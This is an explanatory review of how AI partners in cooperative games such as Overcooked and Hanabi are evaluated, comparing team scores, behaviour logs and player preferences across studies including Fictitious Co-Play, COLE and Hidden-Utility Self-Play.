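# Judging AI partners in cooperative games: scores, behaviour logs and players' preferences

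## How cooperative games are used to test AI partners

An AI partner is a computer player that shares a goal and a score with a human player. Researchers usually test AI partners in small cooperative games, because a game has fixed rules, produces a score, and lets a computer record every move. Most of this work uses Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, or Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards.

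The need for such tests became clear when self-play training, which had worked very well in competitive games, worked badly in cooperative ones. In self-play, a program plays a game repeatedly with copies of itself and keeps whatever raises its score. This method produced programs that beat the best humans at Go and poker. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why it works less well in cooperative games. If one side's gain is the other's loss, a human opponent's mistakes can only help a program that has prepared for a perfect opponent. If the two players share a score, the human's mistakes hurt both, and the program's plan may depend on the human doing exactly what a copy of the program would have done.

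*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show why programs that train together can fail with new partners. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they earn a point if they pull the same one. Two copies of a program that train together, a method called self-play, might settle on lever seven and earn the point every time, while another pair might settle on lever three. A program from the first pair would then never score with one from the second, because each pair's choice is an arbitrary convention that only its members share. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, players who have not trained together do best to pull that one, since it is the only lever that stands out. Guessing among the other nine would earn them 0.11 points on average. Self-play never finds this solution, because two copies can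 earn more by settling on a lever worth 1 point.

### Two kitchens' worth of soup, and a hand of cards

Carroll and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked, a simplified copy of a commercial video game, and their study made it a standard test with people. The kitchen is a grid seen from above. At each time step, a cook moves one square, stands still, or "interacts" with whatever is in front, such as by picking up an onion or putting it in a pot. A soup needs three onions and 20 steps of cooking. A cook then scoops it into a dish and carries it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. In this study, the score for a round (one complete game) covered 400 steps.

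Suppose the pot already holds two onions. The human adds a third, and the soup starts to cook. The AI partner picks up a dish and walks to the pot while the human goes to fetch the first onion for the next soup. Twenty steps later the AI partner serves the soup, and the team has 20 points and a head start on the next 20. Now suppose the human also sees that the soup is nearly done and picks up a dish. Each player's choice is sensible on its own, but nobody is fetching onions, and in a narrow kitchen the two cooks may get in each other's way.

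How much this matters depends on the layout, the map of the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts. In Cramped Room the cooks collide easily, while in Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup without the other. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, but the self-play partners had learned to use only the top one. They stood waiting for the human to serve from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, a circular corridor, self-play partners usually played as if traffic flowed in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) later introduced layouts with tomatoes and more than one recipe to choose from.

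In Hanabi, players can't collide, and the difficulty is communication. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card it places, so the maximum is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so that only the partner can see them. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card restores one token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends when it loses the third.

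At the start of a game, Ana can see that Ben's second card is a red 1 and that he has no other red card. She spends a token to tell him, "Your second card is red." She has told him only the colour, but Ben reasons that she would be unlikely to waste a scarce hint on a useless card. He infers that the card is a 1 and plays it, starting the red stack. Teams need such inferences to play well because, by Bard and colleagues' count, they can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state both the colour and number of all 25 cards they want to play.

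Beginners make the same inference as Ben in their first game, but programs trained by self-play can learn quite different ones. Hu and colleagues examined a program that hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card". Another program, from a separate run of the same training method, treated that hint as "play your second card".

### Self-play, cross-play and play with people

A self-play score is what an AI earns when its partner is a copy of itself. A cross-play score is what it earns with partners it did not train with. Researchers usually measure both by training the same method several times from different random starting points, pairing each resulting program with itself and with every other, and entering the scores in a square table (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*). The average along the diagonal, where each program meets itself, is the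 self-play score, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score. A large gap between the two is a sign of private conventions.

These partners are unfamiliar to each other only in a limited sense, since they all come from one training method and one implementation. Wolski and colleagues tested whether sharing an implementation matters by pairing programs across 11 variant implementations of one training method in a card game called Yokai. Pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85 points, and pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89. For that method and game, testing with partners from a single implementation seems sound, but the comparison did not cover human partners.

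Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner without practising together first. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the term, used it more strictly for a setting in which developers can agree in advance on a training method but not on strategies, and their programs then play together once. In studies with people, the term generally has the looser meaning.

The best-known example of how the three scores can differ comes from Hanabi. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) collected the scores published up to then. For SAD+AUX, a program that learned by self-play and was also trained to guess which of its cards were playable, they list 24.0 in self-play, 21.1 in cross-play and 9.2 with people.

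Siu and colleagues warn against comparing such scores closely, and the original figures from Hu and colleagues show why. The cross-play average over all twelve SAD+AUX models was 17.65; it reached 21.09 only after Hu and colleagues left out the worst model. The figure for people comes from 20 members of a board game club who each played one game with the self-play program. They lost all their lives in 85% of those games, but Hu and colleagues counted the points they had made up to then. The published rules give zero for a lost game, so the average under those rules could have been at most 3.75, with perfect scores in the three surviving games. The size of the drop therefore depends a good deal on which models are included and how lost games are scored, but the program was not a good partner for those 20 people under either scoring method.

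More recently, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write game-playing programs as ordinary code and improve them through trial runs. On one layout of Overcooked V2, a harder successor to the original game, agents from conventional self-play training scored 172 with copies of themselves and 36 in cross-play. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with copies and 191 in cross-play. In Hanabi, an agent combining written code with self-play training scored 24.28 with copies and 21.75 with bots that had learned from records of human games.

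Human proxies are bots that imitate recorded human play and take the place of people in tests. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built proxies for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* because tests with people are expensive and hard to reproduce. Proxies are imperfect substitutes, partly because real people change how they play as they get to know a partner. Chirra and colleagues ran no games with live players and caution against reading their results as evidence of effective coordination with humans in real-world settings. The gap between one program and another has narrowed a great deal, but measuring the gap between programs and people still requires human players.

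### What a score, a log and an opinion can each show

Researchers who test AI partners with human players collect three kinds of evidence. The team score is the points that the human and the AI partner earn together. The behaviour log is a step-by-step record of the round, which researchers later use to count actions and errors. Players also give their own judgements by rating or ranking the partners.

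An invented round shows why one kind of evidence is seldom enough. A practised player and an AI partner spend 1,200 steps in Cramped Room and serve 15 soups, for 300 points. The log shows that the human carried 43 of the 45 onions that went into the pot and served 14 of the soups, while the AI partner spent most of the round standing in a corner. The score is high because the human is quick, but a researcher who had only the score would credit the AI partner with it, since 300 points looks like the result of teamwork. When Carroll and colleagues cleaned their recordings of human pairs, they treated 220 points in about that time as roughly what one person could manage alone.

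In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) analysed the play of 23 people who each played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same AI partner. The team score hardly changed from the first round to the last, but the humans' share of the deliveries recorded in the log rose over time. McDonald and Gonzalez think the AI partner could do most of the job alone, so whatever the humans learned made no visible difference to the score.

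The score matters because it measures what both players were asked to achieve, but it mixes the AI partner's contribution with the human's skill. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that 40 people generally scored lower with AI partners than the AI partners scored with each other, and attributes this to the players' uneven experience of Overcooked. The score also doesn't show who adapted to whom. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to step out of the path of a self-play partner that would take only one route to the counter, so the human was responsible for the points this saved. A solo baseline is an easy safeguard. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) plots the average score of a person playing alone next to the teams' scores, so readers can see whether a partner added anything.

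Behaviour logs can show who did what, provided the researcher counts the right actions. *PopGen* (2026) reports counts from Overcooked games in which programs played both cooks. When the other cook did all the plating and serving, a self-play partner put no onions in the pot, although onions were all that was missing. When the other cook filled the pot but never served, the self-play partner picked up a dish an average of 22 times per round but never scooped any soup. Counting dish pickups as useful work would have overstated its contribution. Logs also don't record how a human player experienced a partner's moves. A partner that stands in a corner of the Cramped Room layout may be stuck, or it may be keeping out of the way of a player who is happy to do everything.

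To learn what players think of a partner, researchers have to ask them. Players can report that a partner was frustrating or hard to read, and their preferences can differ sharply between partners with the same score, as Siu and colleagues found in Hanabi. But these reports are impressions, formed while the players were busy playing. The quick player in the invented round might rate the AI partner lower for idleness, or higher after seeing 300 points on the screen.

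### Setting up a fair comparison

Researchers usually measure players' impressions of an AI partner with Likert items, which are statements or questions answered on a fixed scale, commonly of five or seven points. In the study for *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), players rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way." A high rating is unfavourable on that statement but favourable on the one about whether the partner adapted, so researchers need to account for each statement's direction when averaging the ratings.

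That study had a within-participant design, in which each of the 73 players played one round with each of the six kinds of AI partner. Researchers can then compare the partners within each player, so a generous rater or a skilled cook affects all the partners alike. However, players improve with practice, which can favour later partners, and they also tire, which can favour earlier ones. Researchers deal with this by counterbalancing, which means varying the order from player to player. Hu and colleagues alternated which of two Hanabi programs came first. They also had two different people play each shuffled deck, one with each program, so that neither program benefited from easier cards.

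Blinding means withholding information that might bias players' opinions, such as which AI partner they have or whether their partner is an AI at all. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), researchers gave everyone in their Hanabi games a random username. They also made the AI players pause before moving, and pause longer when the choice was less clear-cut, because instant replies would have revealed that they were AIs.

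Carroll and colleagues used a simpler, between-participants design. They recruited 60 people online, and each person played all five layouts with just one of three AI partners. Two of the partners had trained only with other programs, one by plain self-play and one in a population of programs. The third had trained with a model of human play. Across the whole study, it earned significantly higher scores than either of the others. It was ahead on three layouts and about level with the better of the other two on the rest. Its advantage was smaller than in the researchers' simulations with a human proxy, and they suspected that real people had learned to adapt to the self-play partners. They measured the score, and described their remarks on behaviour as speculation from watching the games. They could not have asked players which partner they preferred, because each player had met only one.

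## Comparing partners after every two rounds: the Fictitious Co-Play study of 2021

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind tested a new training method that needs no recordings of human play. They gave every player a series of AI partners and, after every second round, asked which partner the player preferred.

### How the partners learned to cook

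All the partners used the same learning algorithm and differed only in whom they practised with. The self-play partner practised with itself. In population play (PP), 32 programs learned together in random pairs. For behavioural cloning play (BCP), the researchers trained one program to imitate recorded human play and then trained the AI partner to cook with the imitator, much as Carroll and colleagues had done. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) had two stages. In the first, 32 programs learned separately by self-play, and the researchers kept three copies of each: one from before it had learned anything, one from about the point where it earned half its final score, and the finished program. In the second, a new program practised with all 96 copies, which no longer learned, so only the new program adapted.

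Because the 32 programs learn separately, they pick up different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen. The early copies stand in for people who are still learning the game. To test how much the early copies matter, Strouse and colleagues built a fifth partner that practised only with the finished programs. In 540-step rounds with a human proxy, its team averaged 4.7 deliveries, while the full version's team averaged 10.6. When the other cook was an untrained program, the averages fell to 1.0 and 8.6.

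### Twenty rounds and ten comparisons

The researchers recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The players read the instructions, cooked alone in a short practice round, and then played 20 one-minute rounds with AI partners. They played four rounds on each of the five layouts that Carroll and colleagues had designed, with the layouts in random order. For each layout, the researchers drew four of the five kinds of partner at random, and the player had one round with each. After every second round, the player marked on a five-point scale which of the last two partners they preferred, and how strongly.

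Players earned $4.00 plus ten cents for each dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out at about 67 dishes per person, or between three and four per round.

A player who meets two partners in two different kitchens may compare the kitchens instead of the partners. Both rounds of a pair almost certainly used the same layout, although the study's appendix does not state this outright. Four rounds per layout make exactly two pairs, and the appendix breaks the preferences down by layout, which would make little sense if a pair spanned two kitchens. In a later study, *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) state explicitly that they used the same layout for both partners. Their 59 players spent 45 seconds with each partner, always controlling the same cook, and then chose between the two.

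Strouse and colleagues collected 1,140 judgements, with each person making ten comparisons. Five kinds of partner make ten possible pairings, so each pairing came up about 114 times, or once per player on average. They used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares averages while accounting for the same person supplying many of the data points, and gave each player a separate baseline in the model.

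### More soup, and a preference that soup doesn't explain

Teams with FCP delivered more soups than teams with any other partner, and players preferred FCP to each of the others. In the table, t is the size of a difference divided by its uncertainty, so a larger t means a clearer difference. The p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if no real difference existed.

| Comparison | Deliveries | Players' preference |
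|---|---|---|
| FCP over self-play | t = 12.3, p < 0.001 | t = 4.9, p < 0.001 |
| FCP over PP | t = 8.2, p < 0.001 | t = 2.5, p = 0.011 |
| FCP over BCP | t = 7.8, p < 0.001 | t = 2.0, p = 0.047 |
| FCP over FCP without early copies | t = 14.4, p < 0.001 | t = 3.0, p = 0.003 |
| BCP over PP | no significant difference | t = 3.1, p = 0.003 |

The preferences are much less clear-cut than the deliveries, partly because each partner played about 456 rounds but was compared with any one rival only about 114 times. The preference for FCP over BCP only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Strouse and colleagues adjusted the delivery results for the number of comparisons they made, but they describe no such adjustment for the preferences. A standard correction for four comparisons would require a p value below 0.0125, which the preference over BCP would not meet. They report a strong preference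 for FCP over all the baselines, which is fair for self-play but too strong for BCP. The BCP partner's imitator had also learned from a third less human play per layout than Carroll and colleagues' had, so a version trained on more human play might have done better.

The last row of the table matters most for the method because it shows a preference that researchers could not have found from scores alone. BCP and PP teams did not differ significantly in deliveries, and both partners trailed FCP by almost the same margin, but players preferred BCP to PP.

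The delivery comparison draws on all the rounds that BCP and PP played, but the preference comes only from the hundred or so occasions when a player met them back to back. If BCP happened to deliver more soup in those particular rounds, players may simply have preferred the more productive partner. The published analysis does not compare deliveries within those pairs, which would have tested this. McDonald and Gonzalez asked for preferences in a similar way and found that they matched the scores. Their new partner, trained with randomly varied rewards for different kitchen jobs, beat a self-play partner on both score and preference on four layouts, but did not lead on either measure on Forced Coordination.

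Players' preferences in Strouse and colleagues' study also varied by layout. FCP's deliveries matched or beat the other partners' on all five layouts, but players sometimes preferred another partner on Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. In both, the two cooks work in separate rooms and can't block each other. Players may have liked FCP mainly because it kept out of their way, which would give it less of an advantage on these layouts. The movement data give some support to this explanation.

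### Moving feet and two pots

Strouse and colleagues examined the behaviour logs to find out why players did better with FCP, an analysis they called exploratory. They first measured the share of each round that a cook spent moving. FCP moved 35% of the time, more than any other partner, and it moved the most on every layout except Forced Coordination. They wrote that more movement "may suggest fewer collisions", since a cook who keeps moving isn't stuck behind the other one.

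The caution is justified, because a cook can move a lot by wandering about, and one who stands next to a nearly finished soup may be doing the right thing. The human players themselves rarely moved, and it would be odd to conclude from this that they coordinated worst. One player commented that some partners seemed to know to go around, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". This fits the researchers' reading, but the comment doesn't identify the partners.

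Counting collisions is a more direct test. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* counted them in rounds with 40 people and reports collisions per delivery. The paper's own new partner had the fewest. This measure still depends on the score, because a partner that delivers few soups will have more collisions per soup.

The other measure was how evenly each cook used the pots in layouts with two of them. The researchers calculated the difference between the two pots' shares of the cook's pot use, so 0 means equal use and 1 means the cook used only one pot. The difference was 0.11 for FCP (a split of 55.5% to 44.5%) and 0.14 for humans (57% to 43%). All the other partners strongly favoured one pot. This matches the trouble that Carroll and colleagues' self-play partners had in Asymmetric Advantages.

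However, using the pots equally is only indirect evidence of adaptation. A cook that alternated between them by habit would score close to 0 whatever its human partner did, even if it went to the wrong pot every time. A stricter test would check whether the AI partner went to the right pot each time one needed an onion or a dish.

### What is gained and lost by judging in pairs

A player who answers right after two rounds still remembers both partners clearly and compares them directly. Each player also gives ten answers, far more than the single ranking of all the partners that Yu and colleagues asked for after a period of free play.

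The drawback is that players spend very little time with each partner. Teams deliver only three or four soups per round, so one badly timed collision can lower the score by a quarter or more, and the player can't tell whether it was typical. One-minute rounds also favour partners that players can quickly learn to work with. One player in the FCP study wrote that finding a good strategy took quite a while with some partners and was "almost instant" with others.

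Later researchers gave players more time with their partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute rounds, partly to reduce randomness and partly so that partners had time to adapt to the player within the round. The 36 players in *CooT* (2025) played eight short rounds with each of four partners, which came to more than five minutes per partner, and ranked the partners as they went along.

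The player's experience with the first partner in a pair also affects how they judge the second. Someone who spends a minute in Coordination Ring getting used to a partner that walks clockwise may find the next one clumsy only because it walks the other way. Practice favours the second partner, since a kitchen is easier the second time. Random order should even out such effects across a large group, but they remain in each judgement. The statistical model for the preferences accounted for the player and the partner compared with FCP, but not for which partner came first, so the size of any order effect in this study is unknown.

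Players very probably compared two rounds in the same kitchen, but the kitchen varied between comparisons. One player might compare FCP with BCP in Cramped Room and another in Forced Coordination. These kitchens call for different skills, but the overall preference combines judgements from all the kitchens. Separating the judgements by kitchen leaves only about 23 for each pairing of partners, which is enough to detect only large differences.

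### The same partner in every pair: the COLE study

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, also had people play in pairs of one-minute rounds, but arranged the pairs differently. They were testing Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), a method that builds up a population of programs one at a time. Each new program practises mostly with the existing ones that cooperate badly with the rest.

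Li and colleagues recruited 148 students and kept the data of 130, after dropping questionnaires that were incomplete or had zero for every answer. Each student played two rounds on each of five layouts, one with each of the same two partners, and told the partners apart by hat colour. One partner was always COLE. The other was trained by one of four methods, drawn at random for each student: self-play, population-based training, FCP, or MEP, which trains a population with an added reward for varied behaviour. The researchers randomised which partner came first on each layout, but every student played the layouts in the same order: Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring, Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit.

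After each round, the students used seven-point scales to rate the partner's teamwork, its contribution and how well they understood its intentions. They compared the two partners only once, at the end. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, the average preference for COLE was 0.88 over self-play, 0.85 over FCP, 0.70 over population-based training and 0.68 over MEP. Li and colleagues treat a value above 0.8 as a probability of more than 80% that people will favour COLE. But these are average ratings, and an average of 0.70 could result from nearly everyone slightly preferring COLE or from students having strong but opposing preferences.

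The fixed order of layouts doesn't distort comparisons within a pair, because the student meets both partners in the same kitchen at the same stage of practice. However, it makes differences between layouts hard to interpret. In Cramped Room, every partner except self-play earned about the same score, which Li and colleagues attribute to the layout, where two people can score well with little cooperation. But everyone also played Cramped Room first, and 70 of the 130 students had never played Overcooked, so their own slowness may have hidden differences between the partners. The researchers avoided comparing scores across layouts, but their explanation for Cramped Room relies on such a comparison.

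The order of the layouts may also have affected the answers to the final question. COLE led clearly on three layouts, and every student played two of these, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, last. If the students remembered recent rounds more strongly, this order favoured COLE. Randomising the order would have spread out this advantage, and asking a question after each pair of rounds, as in the FCP study, would have largely prevented it.

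Putting COLE in every pair was an efficient way to answer the researchers' main question, because every student compared COLE with another partner. But no student compared any of the other four partners with each other. FCP did worse against COLE than population-based training did, but the two figures come from separate groups of about 33 people, so they don't show that people would prefer population-based training to FCP. The contrast with COLE may also have affected how students judged the other four, since a rigid partner may be more annoying to someone who has just played with a flexible one. In the FCP study, the point of comparison changed from pair to pair.

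MEP did slightly better than COLE on one layout, Coordination Ring, in both score and ratings. It always walked anticlockwise there, so people quickly learned to fit in with it, while COLE varied its route and got into more conflicts. Li and colleagues say that MEP's predictability led students to misjudge its contribution and teamwork. That seems unfair to the students, because they scored slightly more with MEP and a predictable partner is easier to work with, at least for people who are willing to adapt.

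The same methods ranked differently in later tests with people. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) compared five of them by the scores they earned with human players on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. On both layouts, FCP came second and COLE fourth, ahead only of self-play, and the players' rankings generally agreed with the scores. Each research group had built its own version of FCP from the published description, so a method that beat FCP in one study had beaten only that group's version.

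FCP's training method was still influential in 2026. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a study with 73 players published that year, reports that a new partner scored significantly higher than FCP on these two layouts, although FCP had trained on them and the new partner had not. The new partner's practice partners included early, middle and late copies of self-play programs, an idea taken directly from FCP, but those programs had learned in a large variety of kitchens.

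## Free play before scored play: the Hidden-Utility Self-Play study of 2023

FCP's practice partners differ in their routes and skill, but all of them have learned to earn points. Yu and colleagues doubted that this prepares an AI partner for people, who may also want other things from a game. A player might enjoy making tomato soup, for example, even when onion soup would score faster, and Yu and colleagues thought a good partner should go along with that. The team score doesn't measure this, because the team may earn less by doing what the player likes. Yu and colleagues therefore treated players' feedback as "the fundamental metric", ahead of the score.

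Yu and colleagues designed a layout, Distant Tomato, around this example. Tomato soup and onion soup each earn 20 points, and a soup with both ingredients earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 steps and onion soup in 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better choice. When they trained an FCP partner in this kitchen, all its practice partners settled on onion soup, and so did the FCP partner. If a human put tomatoes in a pot, the FCP partner added onions and spoiled the soup.

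FCP may have behaved this way because the situation was unfamiliar, although the behaviour looks like stubbornness. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) traces most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked to situations that a program rarely or never met in training. For FCP, a pot with tomatoes in it was such a situation. Either way, FCP needed to practise with cooks who use tomatoes.

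### Practice partners with tastes of their own

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the training method that Yu and colleagues proposed, gives some of the practice partners private goals. The researchers listed kitchen events, such as picking up a tomato, putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup, and drew a weight for each event at random from a short list. A program's hidden reward at each step is the weighted sum of the events that occur:

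R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Here φ₁ is the number of times the first event occurs in that step, and w₁ is its weight. A program with a weight of 20 for picking up a tomato and −5 for picking up an onion tends to learn to fetch tomatoes. It learns alongside a second program that is trained on the ordinary score and has to adapt to the first program's habits.

Yu and colleagues trained 36 of these biased programs and kept the 18 whose counts of kitchen events differed most from one another. They added 18 copies of programs from MEP, the method that rewards a population for varied behaviour. The final HSP partner trained with the combined pool of 36. When the researchers left near-duplicates in the pool, the HSP partner's scores with human proxies fell on two of three layouts.

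The Hidden-Utility Self-Play study also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a best response to a score-seeking partner. This proof gives the method limited support, because it covers only players who never adapt and lets the reward depend on every detail of the kitchen. The reward in the working version uses six features on the onion layouts and eleven on the others.

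The weights also gave HSP an advantage in Distant Tomato. The possible weights in that layout were 0, 10 and 20 for picking up a tomato and −5, 0 and 5 for picking up an onion, so partners that preferred tomatoes were probably common in HSP's practice. The layout can show whether such practice helps with real people, but it is a poor test of how HSP handles preferences its developers had not anticipated.

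### Ranking first, scoring afterwards

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 12 to each of five layouts. Three were onion-only layouts from Carroll and colleagues' study: Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The other two were Distant Tomato and Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes. Over 90% of the volunteers had never played Overcooked. Each volunteer played with four AI partners, trained by HSP, FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, another method that builds a varied population.

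In the preparation phase, volunteers played freely with the four partners for as long as they liked, then commented on them and ranked them. In the competition phase, they played 24 rounds, three with each partner in each of the two starting positions, and tried to score as much as possible. The researchers planned about half an hour per person, which leaves little more than a minute per round even without any free play.

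In free play, a volunteer can cook tomato soup, litter the counters with dishes or stand in the way, and see how each partner copes. In the competition phase, people are trying to score, so they will probably avoid the tomatoes and may adapt to whatever the partner does. Yu and colleagues recognised this and also counted actions in that phase's behaviour logs. Researchers later used the same two phases to test partners built on language models.

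To summarise the rankings, Yu and colleagues calculated a preference margin for each pair of partners. If N people ranked the partners, N_A of them put A above B, and N_B put B above A, then:

preference margin of A over B = N_A/N − N_B/N

Suppose 9 of the 12 people on a layout rank HSP above FCP and the other 3 rank FCP above HSP. The margin is 9/12 − 3/12 = 0.50. It would be 1 if everyone preferred HSP and 0 if they were evenly split. One person changing sides would move it by 0.17, so margins from 12 people are rough. The margin also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, whereas the five-point comparisons in the FCP study recorded the difference.

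It isn't entirely clear on what basis the volunteers ranked their partners. The main text says they ranked them by how much each one assisted them, while the appendix mentions whether partners were cooperative and comfortable to play with. These criteria can lead to different rankings, since a partner that does nearly all the cooking helps a beginner a lot but may not be much fun to play with.

### Five kitchens, four partners

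The table shows average team scores in the competition phase, taken over both starting positions, next to the rankings from the preparation phase.

| Layout | HSP | MEP | FCP | TrajDiv | Players' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 327 | 327 | 330 | 324 | HSP first |
| Coordination Ring | 187 | 188 | 183 | 181 | MEP above HSP |
| Counter Circuit | 157 | 136 | 123 | 109 | HSP first |
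| Distant Tomato | 319 | 328 | 336 | 322 | HSP first |
| Many Orders | 383 | 321 | 317 | 324 | HSP first |

On Many Orders and Counter Circuit, HSP did best in the scores, the logs and the rankings. In Many Orders, it took an average of 5.6 soups from the middle pot, while the other partners averaged at most 2.0, and most volunteers remarked on the difference. In Counter Circuit, cooks can save a long walk by passing onions across the central counter. HSP did this more often than the others, and Yu and colleagues report on their project page that it was the only AI partner able to do it from both sides, though when it started at the bottom it tended to move to the top after passing three onions. Its Counter Circuit score was higher than MEP's by about one soup per round.

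On Asymmetric Advantages, the volunteers strongly preferred HSP even though the four scores are almost the same. None of the published log counts covers this layout, so the reason for the preference is unknown. In the second position, HSP and TrajDiv have exactly the same mean (318.8) and standard deviation (48.97), which looks like a copying error.

Coordination Ring is the exception to HSP's success in the rankings. Volunteers ranked MEP above HSP there, though they still preferred HSP to FCP and TrajDiv. The partners' scores hardly differ, and Yu and colleagues say that every partner had reached the highest possible score. There was clearly little left to gain, but their claim is probably too strong. Scores with a given partner had standard deviations of 20 to 39 points, or one to two soups, so many rounds must have fallen short of the best ones.

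The volunteers' comments on this layout are hard to reconcile with their ranking. They complained most about cooks blocking each other, and according to Yu and colleagues' summary, HSP was the only partner that could make way while the others stayed stuck, so one would expect HSP to rank first. Perhaps MEP got stuck less often to begin with because it kept to one direction, as Li and colleagues' version did.

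### The tomato kitchen

Scores and preferences differed most on Distant Tomato. HSP had the lowest average score of the four, 17 points behind FCP, but almost all the volunteers considered it the best partner. The 17-point gap is worth less than one soup, and scores with each partner varied by 60 to 80 points, so it is fairer to say that HSP scored no better than the others than to say it scored worse. A researcher with only the scores would still have had no reason to choose HSP.

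The behaviour logs help explain why the volunteers preferred HSP. Yu and colleagues looked at what each partner added to a pot that held tomatoes but wasn't full. They counted another tomato as a correct placement and an onion, which spoiled the soup, as a wrong one. HSP averaged 1.41 correct placements and 0.21 wrong ones. The other three partners made no correct placements and averaged between 0.37 and 0.41 wrong ones.

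HSP made about half as many wrong placements as the other partners, but that total understates the difference. When the other partners added something to a started tomato soup, they ruined it every time, while HSP ruined it about 13% of the time. The partners may not have had equal opportunities, because volunteers who saw HSP helping with tomatoes may have started more tomato soups with it.

These mistakes barely affect the score. If each wrong placement loses the team one 20-point soup, HSP's advantage is only three or four points per round. But a player who has just carried a tomato across the whole kitchen is likely to mind a wrong placement much more than that small difference suggests.

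Going along with the player may even have lowered HSP's score. When volunteers preferred onions, HSP scored 340, close to FCP's 344. HSP's average over all rounds was about 22 points below its own 340, while FCP's average was only 8 points below its 344. A possible reason is that HSP sometimes followed people into making the slower soup, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

In this layout, training included bonus points, on top of the ordinary score, for adding a tomato to a started tomato soup. FCP, MEP and TrajDiv could seldom earn the bonus because their practice partners were cooking onions. The count of correct placements in the logs therefore measures something HSP had been directly rewarded for doing. It shows that this behaviour carried over to play with people, but it is not independent evidence of a general tendency to help.

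### Why the rankings came first

Yu and colleagues collected rankings only before the competition phase, so that 24 rounds of results would not influence the volunteers' opinions. A volunteer who had just earned 380 points with one partner and 320 with another might well rank the first higher for that reason alone, and the ranking would then add little information beyond the score.

The drawback is that the rankings come from free play in the preparation phase, while the scores and placement counts come from the competition phase. On Distant Tomato, volunteers may have judged HSP on how it handled tomatoes in free play, then mostly cooked onions when points mattered. They might have ranked FCP first if the researchers had asked again after the scored rounds. A second ranking would have shown whether opinions changed with the goal, and the placement counts can't do this.

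Free play also changes what the scores measure. When the scored rounds began, the volunteers already knew the four partners and could work around their faults. This probably raised the scores of awkward but predictable partners the most, and may partly explain why the scores on three of the five layouts are so close. In the FCP study, players had one minute with each partner and no practice with it beforehand.

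### Slowing the AI partner down

A program can act at every step of the game, far faster than a person can press keys. In earlier trials, Yu and colleagues found that people commonly felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner because they could contribute little to the score. The researchers therefore inserted seven idle steps before each of the AI partner's moves.

Slowing the partner to a human pace makes the human's work count for more. At full speed, a partner might serve most of the soups by itself, and the score would mainly reflect how well it cooks alone. When the team needs both cooks, a partner that ignores the middle pot or ruins a soup has less chance to make up for it. The slower pace also removes an irritation that might have hidden other differences in the rankings.

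Yu and colleagues slowed all four AI partners equally, so comparisons among them are still fair, but the results apply only to slowed partners. All four had learned with partners that moved as fast as they did, and a slowed cook blocks a narrow corridor for longer. The scores also can't be compared directly with those from studies in which the AI partner moved at full speed.

Other researchers have made similar adjustments. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* limited how often its AI partners could act, to match human ability. In the Hanabi games of *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, the pauses that disguised the AI players also hid that one of them took longer than the other to calculate its moves.

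### How much of human play a proxy covers

Before testing the partners with volunteers, Yu and colleagues tested them with Carroll and colleagues' human proxies. These proxies worked only in onion kitchens, so the team could not use them on Distant Tomato or Many Orders.

To see how closely the proxies resembled human players, Yu and colleagues calculated the share of the onions that each player put in the pots and the share of the soups that each player delivered in every recorded game. People varied widely, with some doing most of the cooking and few of the deliveries, and others the reverse. The proxies' games covered only part of that range. The two shares describe a player's style only crudely, and they also depend on the other cook, but a proxy that misses part of the range on such simple measures is unlikely to capture subtler habits.

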